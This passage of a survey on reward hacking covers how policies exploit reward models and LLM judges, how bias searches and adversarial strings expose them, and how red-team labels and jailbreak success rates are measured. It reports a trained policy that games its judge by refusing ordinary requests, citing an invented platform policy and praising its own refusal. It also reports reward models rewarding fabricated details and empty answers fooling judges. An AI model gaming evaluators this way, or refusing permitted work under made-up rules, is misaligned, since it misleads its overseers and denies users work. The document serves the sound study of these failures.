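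### Ordinary training as an unintended attacker

Ordinary training also finds a judge's errors, but it doesn't depend on them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. An ordinary policy can raise its score through either quality or bias. Adv-RM's attacker has to rely on bias because the $-\lambda R_2$ term penalizes quality.

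This explains why the over-trained policy was such a weak attacker in Bukharin and colleagues' comparison. Most of its responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. But small quirks can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favored such mentions and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor did. An attacker like Adv-RM would probably never report this flaw, because a good answer that mentions a goblin is still fairly good.

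Longer training against a judge can produce much worse results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used its scores to train smaller judges, only some of which reasoned before scoring, and then trained policies against these judges.

Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges hacked them. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

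With the reasoning judges, the gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had stopped answering the prompts. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbids writing essays. It then added a marker that appeared to end the response, praised the refusal as correct, and quoted an invented policy that banned that exact request. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

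Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this pattern didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. It scored 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but a policy trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses scored 86%. Policies that started from two other base models didn't do as well, so the outcome depends partly on what the starting model tends to write.

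Ordinary accuracy tests did not predict how training against a judge would affect the gold score. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, yet training against them had opposite effects on that score. The effect depended on whether the smaller judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Training against reasoning judges that hadn't led to the usual reward hacking, in which the gold score falls. A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the first judge also fool the second.

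Adv-RM would have missed this failure if gpt-oss-120b had served as $R_2$, because both judges overrated the response. A common way of monitoring training would have missed it too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of reward hacking. One judge can be consistently more generous without making the gap grow, but when a policy finds something that fools both judges, their scores rise together.

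## Searching for reward model flaws without training an attacker

Adv-RM produces many texts, which somebody has to read to work out what the reward model got wrong. Developers can also search for flaws with language models that they don't train for the job, for example by having a model guess the flaw in words and then test the guess. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search of this kind for features that raise a response's reward while making the response worse.

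### Guessing a flaw and testing it

To test a feature $A$, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", a language model rewrites a response so that it has the feature and otherwise changes as little as possible. The reward model's preference for the feature is the average difference in score between the two versions:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also compares the versions. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which it picks the version with the feature, with a tie counting as half. The feature is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favors the feature but the judge more often picks the version without it. As with Adv-RM's second reward model, the search misses any flaw that the judge shares.

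Wang and colleagues ran the search separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging and political opinions, because a reward model may like a feature only in some contexts. The one they studied favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. For each topic, the search works as follows:

1. Six open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
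2. A language model receives several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and lists features that might explain the differences. The researchers don't mention reward model biases, because the model might then just list the famous ones. They also reverse the scores, so the model looks for what is wrong with the answers that the reward model in fact liked best.
3. After merging similar suggestions, 64 candidates remain.
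4. The reward model scores rewritten responses for each candidate on a small batch of prompts, and the weakest candidates drop out. The judge, which is the main expense, then compares pairs for the others.
5. The search keeps 16 candidates, favoring those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations of each, and the tests start again. After five rounds of tests, ten candidates remain.

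With so many candidates, some will look like biases by chance. The researchers therefore test the final ten on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies in case a result depends on how one model rewrites text. The reward model's preference for a feature and the judge's preference against it must both be significant at $p < 0.05$ after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each $p$-value by the number of candidates tested, so with ten candidates the uncorrected value must be below 0.005. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and any feature that people wouldn't mind.

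### What the search found

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, the same RewardBench 2 leader that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. It produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested these on prompts not used in the search, requiring $p < 0.01$ and agreement between at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

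The strangest candidate was triple spaces between words, which came up under the topic of political opinions. It started from one sampled response that contained a typo.

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
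| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so neither was a bias. They survived because the filter removes only a limited share of the candidates in each round, and because the judge's strong preference against them counted in their favor. A stricter filter would have removed them before they led to anything interesting.

The preference for triple spaces also appeared in most of the conversational topics, but it was small. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48 on this reward model in the gibberish experiment, so a difference of 0.41 points would matter only between responses with similar scores.

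The reward model's preference for invented details was much larger. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher rewards to responses with short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader flaw, so they wrote their own feature, which adds specific false details about the event that aren't obviously wrong. Adding these raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs. A policy trained against this reward model could learn to make things up convincingly, which is the behavior Wen and colleagues reported.

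Some of the other candidates are less convincing. One adds a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Many of the original responses in the published examples are bare refusals like "I can't help with that", so the suggestion makes them slightly fuller answers. The reward model may score them higher for that reason alone, and it is debatable whether the suggestion makes them worse.

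### More rounds or more guesses

A simpler search would propose many candidates at once and keep the best, which is best-of-$N$ applied to guesses. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each with 320 candidates. The version with five rounds and four variations per surviving candidate did best, followed by the one with three rounds and eight variations. The single-round version came last, although it also included variations that were written before any testing. However, each version ran only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

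Searches that generate the same number of candidates don't necessarily use the same number of tokens either. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) studied searches for computer programs that repeatedly vary the best candidates. Each candidate produced this way used about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, largely because the prompt also contained earlier programs. When both methods had the same number of tokens, repeated variation beat independent attempts by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

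This objection is weaker for the bias search, where most of the money is spent on judging. Under the published settings, the five-round version runs at most 11,264 tests of a candidate on a prompt and each of the others runs at most 10,240, so a larger budget probably doesn't explain the ranking.

A test with planted biases gives a better reason to use several rounds. Wang and colleagues used one reward model as both target and judge. Whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as opening with "Sure", they raised its score in one role and lowered it in the other. They also added random noise to the scores in both roles, then checked whether the language model in step 2 would suggest the feature.

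The model often identified the planted bias even when noise nearly hid it, so it was probably guessing partly from the answers and not only from the scores. It did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and the rest did not. With only ten trials per setting, these results are rough. But a model that reads sampled answers can hardly suggest a feature that none of them has. Wang and colleagues found triple spaces in 0% of the sampled responses, so the search needed the variations to find that feature.

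An exhaustive search is feasible for very short answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token in the vocabulary as a one-token answer, which revealed systematic differences in values between reward models built on different base models. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token answers, so a search for longer answers needs some guidance.

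### Letting the reward model choose the words

The reward model can provide that guidance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses it to steer a language model as it writes, much as ALICE used a toxicity classifier. The method, REFORM, looks for clearly good responses that the reward model scores low and clearly bad ones that it scores high.

To find overrated bad responses, they start with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on preference data with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad ones. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

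$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^-(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The first term is the reward for the text so far, including the new token. As in ALICE, another term favors likely tokens and keeps the text readable; here it is weighted by $\alpha$.

REFORM looks for underrated good responses by steering a normally trained policy toward low rewards. This steering uses scores for unfinished text, which are only a rough guide because reward models learn from complete responses. A bad variant counts as a reward model failure if it scores above the original good response to the prompt, and a good variant counts as one if it scores below the original bad response.

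Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and with prompting a language model to vary a preset list of attributes. These simpler methods found overrated bad responses about as well as REFORM, but they mostly failed to find underrated good ones. Raising REFORM's limit of five tokens per step to ten or more uncovered more overrated bad responses, but these were harder to read.

The starting policy is supposed to guarantee that a response is good or bad, but steering can undo this. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked the variants, but only for harmfulness. In one published example, a user asks what to put in a shampoo bottle as a prank, and the supposedly good variant is a rambling, misspelled refusal. The reward model gives it −3.56, compared with 0.73 for a response that suggests cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules. The refusal is less harmful but useless, so the low score isn't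 a clear error.

### Answers with nothing in them

An answer with no content is much easier to label, because it can't be correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered by accident that an LLM judge could approve such answers. They were training a policy to solve problems, and the judge compared each answer with a reference solution. The judge kept approving the policy's answers even when they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only openings such as "Solution".

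Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such answers, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. A false positive here is an empty or wrong answer that the judge accepts as correct. The last column gives the highest false positive rate for any combination of answer and question set.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
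| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may do better. But bigger judges weren't reliably safer, as the two Qwen models show. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. When the judge reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

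Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better in mathematics. On grade-school problems, it cut the larger Qwen model's rate from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been checking whether the reference solution fitted the question and paying little attention to the answer. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see the question for those anyway.

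*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for short answers like these. The method has the judge model start writing a solution and follows its most likely continuations, keeping up to 300 candidates at the first token and narrowing to five by the seventh. It then submits each string to the judge as a complete answer and keeps those for which the judge gives "Yes" a higher score than "No". The idea is that a policy might also write, during training, text to which another language model assigns high probability.

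Li and colleagues tested six judges on four question sets and measured how often at least one string fooled the judge. The rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations. These rates overstate how easily a single string fooled a judge, because a judge could be tested on hundreds of strings per question. The median success rate of a single string was about 30%. The strings also worked less well when Li and colleagues added them to a wrong solution instead of submitting them in place of one. The average rate was then 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

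Simple filters help some judges far more than others. Most strings that fooled Omni-Judge contained special formatting markers, and filtering out strings with suspicious features like these cut its false positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also fooled it.

Even very short strings can have the wrong label. When Li and colleagues ran the search on Omni-Judge in its own prompt format, 526 strings changed its verdict to "Yes", but 491 of them contained the correct answer.

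The search only partly predicted what a policy would exploit. Li and colleagues trained a small policy against Qwen3-30B in 20 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty answers. The search covered strings of one to seven tokens, so it never tested an empty one. A few hundred of the policy's other outputs resembled strings the search had found.

### Repairing a model with descriptions or examples

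Once someone has confirmed the label on a bad response, developers can add the response to the training data and test the next version of the reward model on it. But a single response doesn't identify what caused the wrong score, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge about the failures they retrain on. The model may learn to reject that text and still have the underlying bias.

Developers can test a description such as "invents specific details" on new prompts, look for the pattern in a policy's outputs, and use it to generate as many training examples as they need. But the description is only true on average, and it may be too narrow, as the description of unsourced quotations was.

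Zhao and colleagues' repair shows that describing a flaw can help fix it. They recognized that the judges were accepting openings without content, so they cut 20,000 solutions off after the first sentence, labeled them wrong and added them to the training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the ten test answers, including the punctuation marks, even though none of the ten was in the new data.

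Knowing the kinds of failure also helps in choosing examples for retraining. Li and colleagues sorted their strings into nine kinds and retrained Omni-Judge on ten strings that covered all nine. Its false positive rate on strings from other model families fell from 30.4% to 4.0%. Retraining instead on the ten strings that had fooled judges on the most questions raised the rate to 98.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

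*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on described flaws with adding more ordinary data. A language model added a flaw, such as padding, to the worse response in a pair and left the better one unchanged. Retraining one 7-billion-parameter reward model on these targeted pairs raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. On a second test, of biases in judging, the targeted pairs raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, and ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%. For a stronger reward model, the targeted pairs beat ordinary data by less than half a point on both tests.

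Fixing one flaw can also push a policy toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a policy against Skywork-V2-8B with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. To catch such side effects, developers have to train a policy against the repaired reward model, or at least use that reward model to select responses, and then check for flaws other than the one they fixed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repair efforts and found none with enough reported evidence to show that a bias had been removed without creating a new problem.

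## Where labels come from and how often they are wrong

Developers who retrain an evaluator on its failures, or count how many remain, need to know which of its verdicts were wrong. The label they check against can come from a person, from the text an attack started with, from another model, or from a program that checks the answer. Researchers have measured error rates for each of these sources, ranging from well under 1% to about half of all labels.

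### People

Human labels are the usual standard for judging all other labels, so their own errors are hard to measure. Researchers can measure how often two people disagree. For Ziegler and colleagues' test snippets, two people disagreed 0.39% of the time on ordinary text and 10.2% of the time on adversarial text. If each person errs independently with probability $e$, two people disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which implies an error rate of about 0.2% on ordinary snippets and 5.4% on adversarial ones.

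The real error rates may be higher, because comparing two people's labels can't reveal a mistake they both make. Both will probably miss a barely detectable injury in a snippet.

Redwood had new labelers label ten snippets first, and staff compared the answers with their own. Staff also audited a share of the later labels. The labeling page didn't show where a snippet came from, so labelers couldn't directly tell that they were reading an attack. When two people disagreed about a test snippet, a more trusted auditor decided.

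The training snippets were labeled less carefully, and 89% had only one label. When labelers tied, Redwood used the most injurious answer. It also trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as an injury. Both rules turn doubtful cases into false alarms, which suits a filter meant to miss as few injuries as possible.

### Labels carried over from a seed text

An attacker that rewrites a labeled text usually keeps the old label. Several teams have tested whether the old label still fits by asking people to label the rewritten texts. Most of the attacks they checked swap words or characters, which changes the text less than a free rewrite by a language model does. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 such attacks on toxic comments and tweets and collected 936,742 altered texts that fooled a classifier.

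The table gives the share of successful attacks that kept their original label, according to people.

| Source | Task | Attack | Kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Sentiment | Nine word-swapping attacks | 71.9% |
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | Sentiment | People swapping words | 58% |
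| Same | Sentiment | Four word-swapping programs | 82% to 93% |
| Roth and colleagues | Sentiment | Paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning | 59% |
| Same | Sentiment | Strongest word-swapping attack | 50% |
| Same | Sentiment | The paraphraser before training | 100% |
| *TCAB* | Sentiment | Twelve automated attacks | 51% |
| Same | Abuse | Twelve automated attacks | 81% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Toxicity | 25 word and character attacks | 88.5% |

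These rates are only roughly comparable. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people gave even the unaltered reviews their official label only 88.8% of the time, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the shortfall and ordinary disagreement for the other 11. In *TCAB*, a text whose typical rating was neutral counted as having lost its label. The first two studies both included the BAE attack, which kept the label 55.4% of the time in one and 82% in the other. The second study used only full film reviews, where a few changed words may matter less.

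*TCAB* applied the same attacks to sentiment and abuse examples, and the abuse examples kept their labels far more often, which is encouraging for work on safety filters. A single word can determine the sentiment of a short review, whereas an abusive comment often stays abusive after a word or two is changed.

The way an attack chooses replacement words also affects how often the original label still holds. Among the nine attacks in the table's first row, the three that use a language model to choose replacements kept the label 55% to 71% of the time, while five of the other six kept it 75% to 88% of the time. A model that fills in a blank picks a word that fits the sentence, and "dull" fits a film review as well as "brilliant" does, so the replacement can reverse the review's sentiment.

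Most importantly, successful attacks change the correct label more often than failed ones. When people swapped words in film reviews, 90% of the edits that failed to fool the classifier kept their sentiment, compared with only 58% of the edits that succeeded. The figures were 97% and 82% for the BAE attack, and 98% and 86% for the Genetic attack. The same selection effect filled Redwood's paraphrases with harmless texts. Because of it, a label-preservation rate measured on all of an attacker's output overstates how often successful attacks preserve the label.

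Automatic checks don't reliably catch rewrites that change the label. Every successful rewrite from Roth and colleagues' trained paraphraser had passed tests for contradiction and similarity in meaning, yet 41% of those that people checked had changed the label. The untrained paraphraser faced the same tests, and none of its rewrites were found to have changed the label. Training evidently taught the model to find rewrites that the tests wrongly accept. The human check was small, and Roth and colleagues warn that such rates depend heavily on the instructions and on how strict the raters are.

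### Other models as judges

A stronger language model can label far more texts than people can, but its labels may be much worse. Bukharin and colleagues had people and two language models, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, judge their attacks on reward models. Against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, the attack success rate was 83% when people judged the attacks and 24% when Llama 405B did.

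If the human labels were correct, Llama missed about 70% of the real failures. The human check covered only 50 samples, but a 59-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Llama may have given the gibberish in these responses as little weight as the reward model did. A developer who relied on Llama alone would have concluded that the reward model was fairly robust.

Adv-RM, the method behind these attacks, uses low scores from a second reward model as its labels. In the simulated setting, the gold reward confirmed 99.3% of the attacks on training prompts under the easier of the two tests. People confirmed 79% to 100% of the attacks on the three real reward models, so up to 21% of the labels were wrong.

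Zhu and colleagues used models to clean up labels that had been carried over. In the last step of their filter, they kept a text only if two models classified it as toxic: a prompted 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which was right 76% of the time, and a classifier fine-tuned on human labels. People then labeled samples of 200 texts from before and after this step, and the share they labeled toxic rose from 88.0% to 94.2%.

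The filter that produced this improvement removed 137,110 texts. By those percentages, about 104,000 of them were really toxic, so it discarded roughly three correctly labeled attacks for every mislabeled one. This ratio is uncertain because it is based on samples of 200. Losing texts matters little when a program can generate more, but other models also failed to recognize the discarded attacks as toxic, so these may well be the most useful for retraining.

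### Programs that check the answer

If a labeling rule can be written as code, a program can apply it the same way every time. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for guards that check an AI agent's actions against a company's policies. For a typical policy, such as a limit of $500 per transfer, the program compares the proposed amount with the limit and returns "compliant" or "violation", or "unknown" if it lacks the information to decide.

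In this setup, an attacker language model writes a request meant to make the agent break a particular rule. The agent may do something else, so the label describes the action the agent proposed, not what the attacker intended. This avoids one problem with carried-over labels.

Shang and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, label the same actions. The table compares the two sets of labels on 3,311 records.

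| Program's label | Judge: compliant | Judge: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,930 | 11 |
| Violation | 180 | 915 |
| Unknown | 146 | 129 |

The judge agreed with the program in 94% of the cases where the program reached a verdict. It cleared 16% of the actions that the program flagged as violations, but flagged only 0.6% of those that the program cleared. Sonnet 5 also acted as the agent that proposed the actions, and Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the actions and labels may share biases.

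Nobody has settled whether the program or the judge was right in each of these cases. The program may be too strict if its code leaves out an exception that a reader of the policy would recognize. The judge also gave a definite answer on all 275 records that the program couldn't decide, and nothing shows which answers were guesses.

### Why 95% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 1% of them cause real failures in the target. The labeler correctly labels 95% of the real failures and 95% of the other attempts, about the accuracy of one Redwood labeler on adversarial snippets. It confirms 95 of the 100 real failures, but also wrongly confirms 495 of the other 9,900 attempts. Only 95 of the 590 confirmed failures, about 16%, are real.

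The same labeler would report 500 failures for a target that had none. A developer who knows the labeler's error rates can correct the total. If $q$ is the share of attempts that the labeler confirms, $\eta$ the share of real failures it confirms and $\phi$ the share of other attempts it wrongly confirms, the estimated share of real failures is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - \phi}{\eta - \phi}$$

In the example this gives $(0.059 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.01$, the correct value. But the estimate is very sensitive to $\phi$. If the developer believes $\phi$ is 4% when it is 5%, the estimate doubles to about 2%. The correction also gives only a total, but retraining requires knowing which failures are real.

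If a second labeler with the same accuracy checks the 590 confirmed cases, about 90 real failures and 25 false ones remain, so 78% are real. A third labeler raises the share to nearly 99%, but by then the three rounds of checking have discarded 14 of the original 100 failures. These figures assume that the labelers make independent mistakes. Asking the same model three times would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its errors.

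In real test sets, too, a small share of wrong labels can account for much of a strong filter's apparent error rate, even if it hardly affects a weak filter's score. The best of four filters that Zhu and colleagues tested, NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5, passed 8.9% of the filtered attacks made from Wikipedia comments. But nearly 6% of the filtered collection isn't toxic. If NeMo Guardrails passed all of those harmless texts, they would make up about two thirds of its apparent failures. The true share is probably lower, because NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60% of the texts in a set of harmless comments altered to cause false alarms.

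### Safeguards

One remedy is to throw out cases the labeler can't decide. Shang and colleagues kept an episode in their test sets only if the program reached a definite verdict and a person approved the judge's label. The program's checks removed 27% of the candidates for the main test and 38% for a second test with unfamiliar scenarios. A reviewer who couldn't see the labels later judged 100 of the remaining episodes and agreed with the label on 98. In both disagreements, the episode was labeled a violation but the reviewer considered it harmless.

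Discarding so many episodes makes the test easier. The discarded episodes include those where it was hard to tell whether the agent broke a rule, and a guard may do worse on these. The error rates that Shang and colleagues report apply only to clear cases.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a procedure that Uber uses for unlabeled conversations from its live systems. Uber's guardrail keeps each AI agent to its intended job, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice. A stronger model receives the conversation and a description of the agent's job, and predicts whether the agent should have allowed the conversation. It doesn't receive the guardrail's decision, which might sway it. Independent reviewers then decide every case where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. A disagreement doesn't count as an error by either one until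 the reviewers have decided.

Reviewers check a sample of the agreements to catch mistakes that both models make. Suppose 10,000 conversations produce 400 disagreements, and reviewers find that the guardrail was wrong in 150 of them. They also check one in 20 of the 9,600 agreements, or 480, and find five in which both models were wrong, so the agreements probably contain about 100 errors in total. The guardrail's estimated error rate is then 2.5%, compared with 1.5% if reviewers had checked only the disagreements.

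Pal and colleagues also keep labeling separate from repair. The program that suggests changes to the guardrail's rules can't alter labels. They don't test a change on the examples that prompted it, and they keep variants from the same attack campaign together, either all in the test set or all outside it. Otherwise a new rule could look successful just because it fits the attack that prompted it.

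Developers have to settle the labeling rule before they count errors, because the same guardrail decisions can give error rates that vary with the rule. Pal and colleagues' benchmark includes 180 messages that combine an allowed request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data to an outsider. Their guardrail blocked 92% of these. If such messages should be blocked, its overall false-positive rate is 3.6%. If they should be approved because part of the request is legitimate, the rate is 17.1%.

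### What wrong labels do to a retrained target

A wrong label in the store of failures is worse than one in ordinary training data. Every supposed false negative in the store is a text that the target passed, so if the text is really harmless, the target was right and retraining will push it strongly toward the wrong answer. If the target gives a harmless text a 0.02 probability of being harmful, the usual training loss is $-\log 0.98 \approx 0.02$ with the correct label, so the text barely affects the model, but $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.9$ with the wrong label.

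Whether this does noticeable damage depends on how many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues retrained two toxicity classifiers on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered attacks. In the table, "missed" is the share of toxic test attacks the classifier passed, and "false alarms" is the share of altered harmless comments it flagged.

| Attacks added to the training data | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
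|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered toxic attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered toxic attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered toxic and harmless attacks, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Filtering cut the share of wrong labels from about 11% to 6%, but this made almost no difference to the retrained classifiers. Misses fell by two points for one classifier and rose slightly for the other, while false alarms fell by about one point for both. This result applies only to error rates in that range. In the example with 10,000 attempts, 84% of the confirmed failures were false, and a classifier retrained on those would mostly learn to flag harmless text.

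The lack of harmless examples did far more damage than the wrong labels. Retraining on toxic attacks alone raised the share of altered harmless comments that Detoxify flagged from 1.6% to 23%. Adding harmless attacks, repeated often enough to balance the toxic ones, reduced this to 4.0% without increasing the misses. A developer who sees false alarms rise after retraining may blame bad labels when the cause is that the stored attacks cover only one kind of failure.

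Shang and colleagues compared guards trained on labels from different sources. After ten rounds of attack and retraining, the guard trained on the LLM judge's labels let through 8.2% of attacks in the main test and blocked 7.5% of harmless episodes. The guard trained on the program's labels let through 11.4% and blocked 6.5%. One would expect the opposite, since the judge had cleared many actions that the program labeled as violations. Each guard trained on examples from its own run, so the labels may not explain the difference.

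The comparison may also favor the first guard, because the same judge labeled its training data and proposed the test labels. If the judge makes the same mistake in both, a guard that has learned the mistake is marked correct for repeating it. The checks by the program and a person should have removed most such cases here, but a developer who uses one judge for both jobs without other checks has no way to notice them.

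## How many failures models find compared with people

With reliable labels, developers can count the failures that each attacker finds, but they still have to decide what to count. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Neither rate measures how many different failures an attacker found. Few studies report the failure yield, which is the number of confirmed, distinct failures found for a given amount of effort.

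These measures can rank two attackers in opposite orders. Suppose attackers A and B each make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios. A repeats one trick, which works half the time in four scenarios and never in the other six. B succeeds in only 3% of attempts, but it succeeds in every scenario, and each success uses a different trick.

| Measure | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20% | 3% |
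| Scenarios with at least one success | 4 of 10 | 9 or 10 of 10 |
| Distinct ways of succeeding | 1 | about 30 |

The result also depends on the number of attempts per scenario. With one attempt in each, A would succeed in two scenarios on average, and B would usually succeed in none.

An attack that works with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $K$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% after 392 attempts. They took the number 392 from Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreaks, attacks that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for an older one, but they gave their method 392 attempts per request and the older one only one.

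Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply complied. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Extra attempts can easily be mistaken for skill, which is a particular problem when comparing a program with a person, who gets tired.

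### People and programs against a sentiment classifier

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) comes closest to a direct comparison on a learned evaluator. In the study, 43 crowdworkers tried to make a classifier mislabel the sentiment of 170 film reviews. They could only replace individual words, and they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. After each change, they saw the classifier's new prediction and confidence, with the words that most influenced the prediction highlighted.

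Four programs attacked the same reviews. BAE chooses replacement words with a language model, while the others mainly use words with related meanings. Other people then rated the results for sentiment and, on a five-point scale, for naturalness. The third column below is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that kept their label. The last two columns cover only those valid successes.

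| Attacker | Success rate | Success with label kept | Loss of naturalness | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | about 28% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | about 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | about 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | about 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | about 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People rank third by raw success, but last when only edits that preserve the correct label are counted. Their successful edits didn't differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. But with only about 50 valid human successes, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

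People needed far fewer queries, though the count excludes the queries used to produce the highlighting. The researchers note that nobody can ask a person to try thousands of changes to one review. They didn't test how each program would do if stopped after 11 queries.

Swapping words also suits a program better than a person. When the same crowdworkers wrote their own reviews to fool the classifier, they succeeded about 80% of the time. The study didn't analyze those reviews further, so some may not have had the intended sentiment. Even so, the 48.8% figure is weak evidence of how well people do when they can write whatever they like.

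### Do people and models find the same failures?

Perez and colleagues compared their attacks on a chatbot with 2,598 human questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset in which paid writers had tried to provoke other chatbots. The attacker with the strongest KL penalty roughly matched these questions in success rate and variety.

People more often provoked the chatbot by being rude to it. Of their questions, 36% were offensive, compared with at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the zero-shot attacker. The models' milder style may therefore be more useful against a harm classifier.

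Perez and colleagues also looked for failures that people had missed. They listed the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies most strongly associated with offensiveness, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the human dataset. They made a similar list from the model's questions, and people had never used 35 of those phrases.

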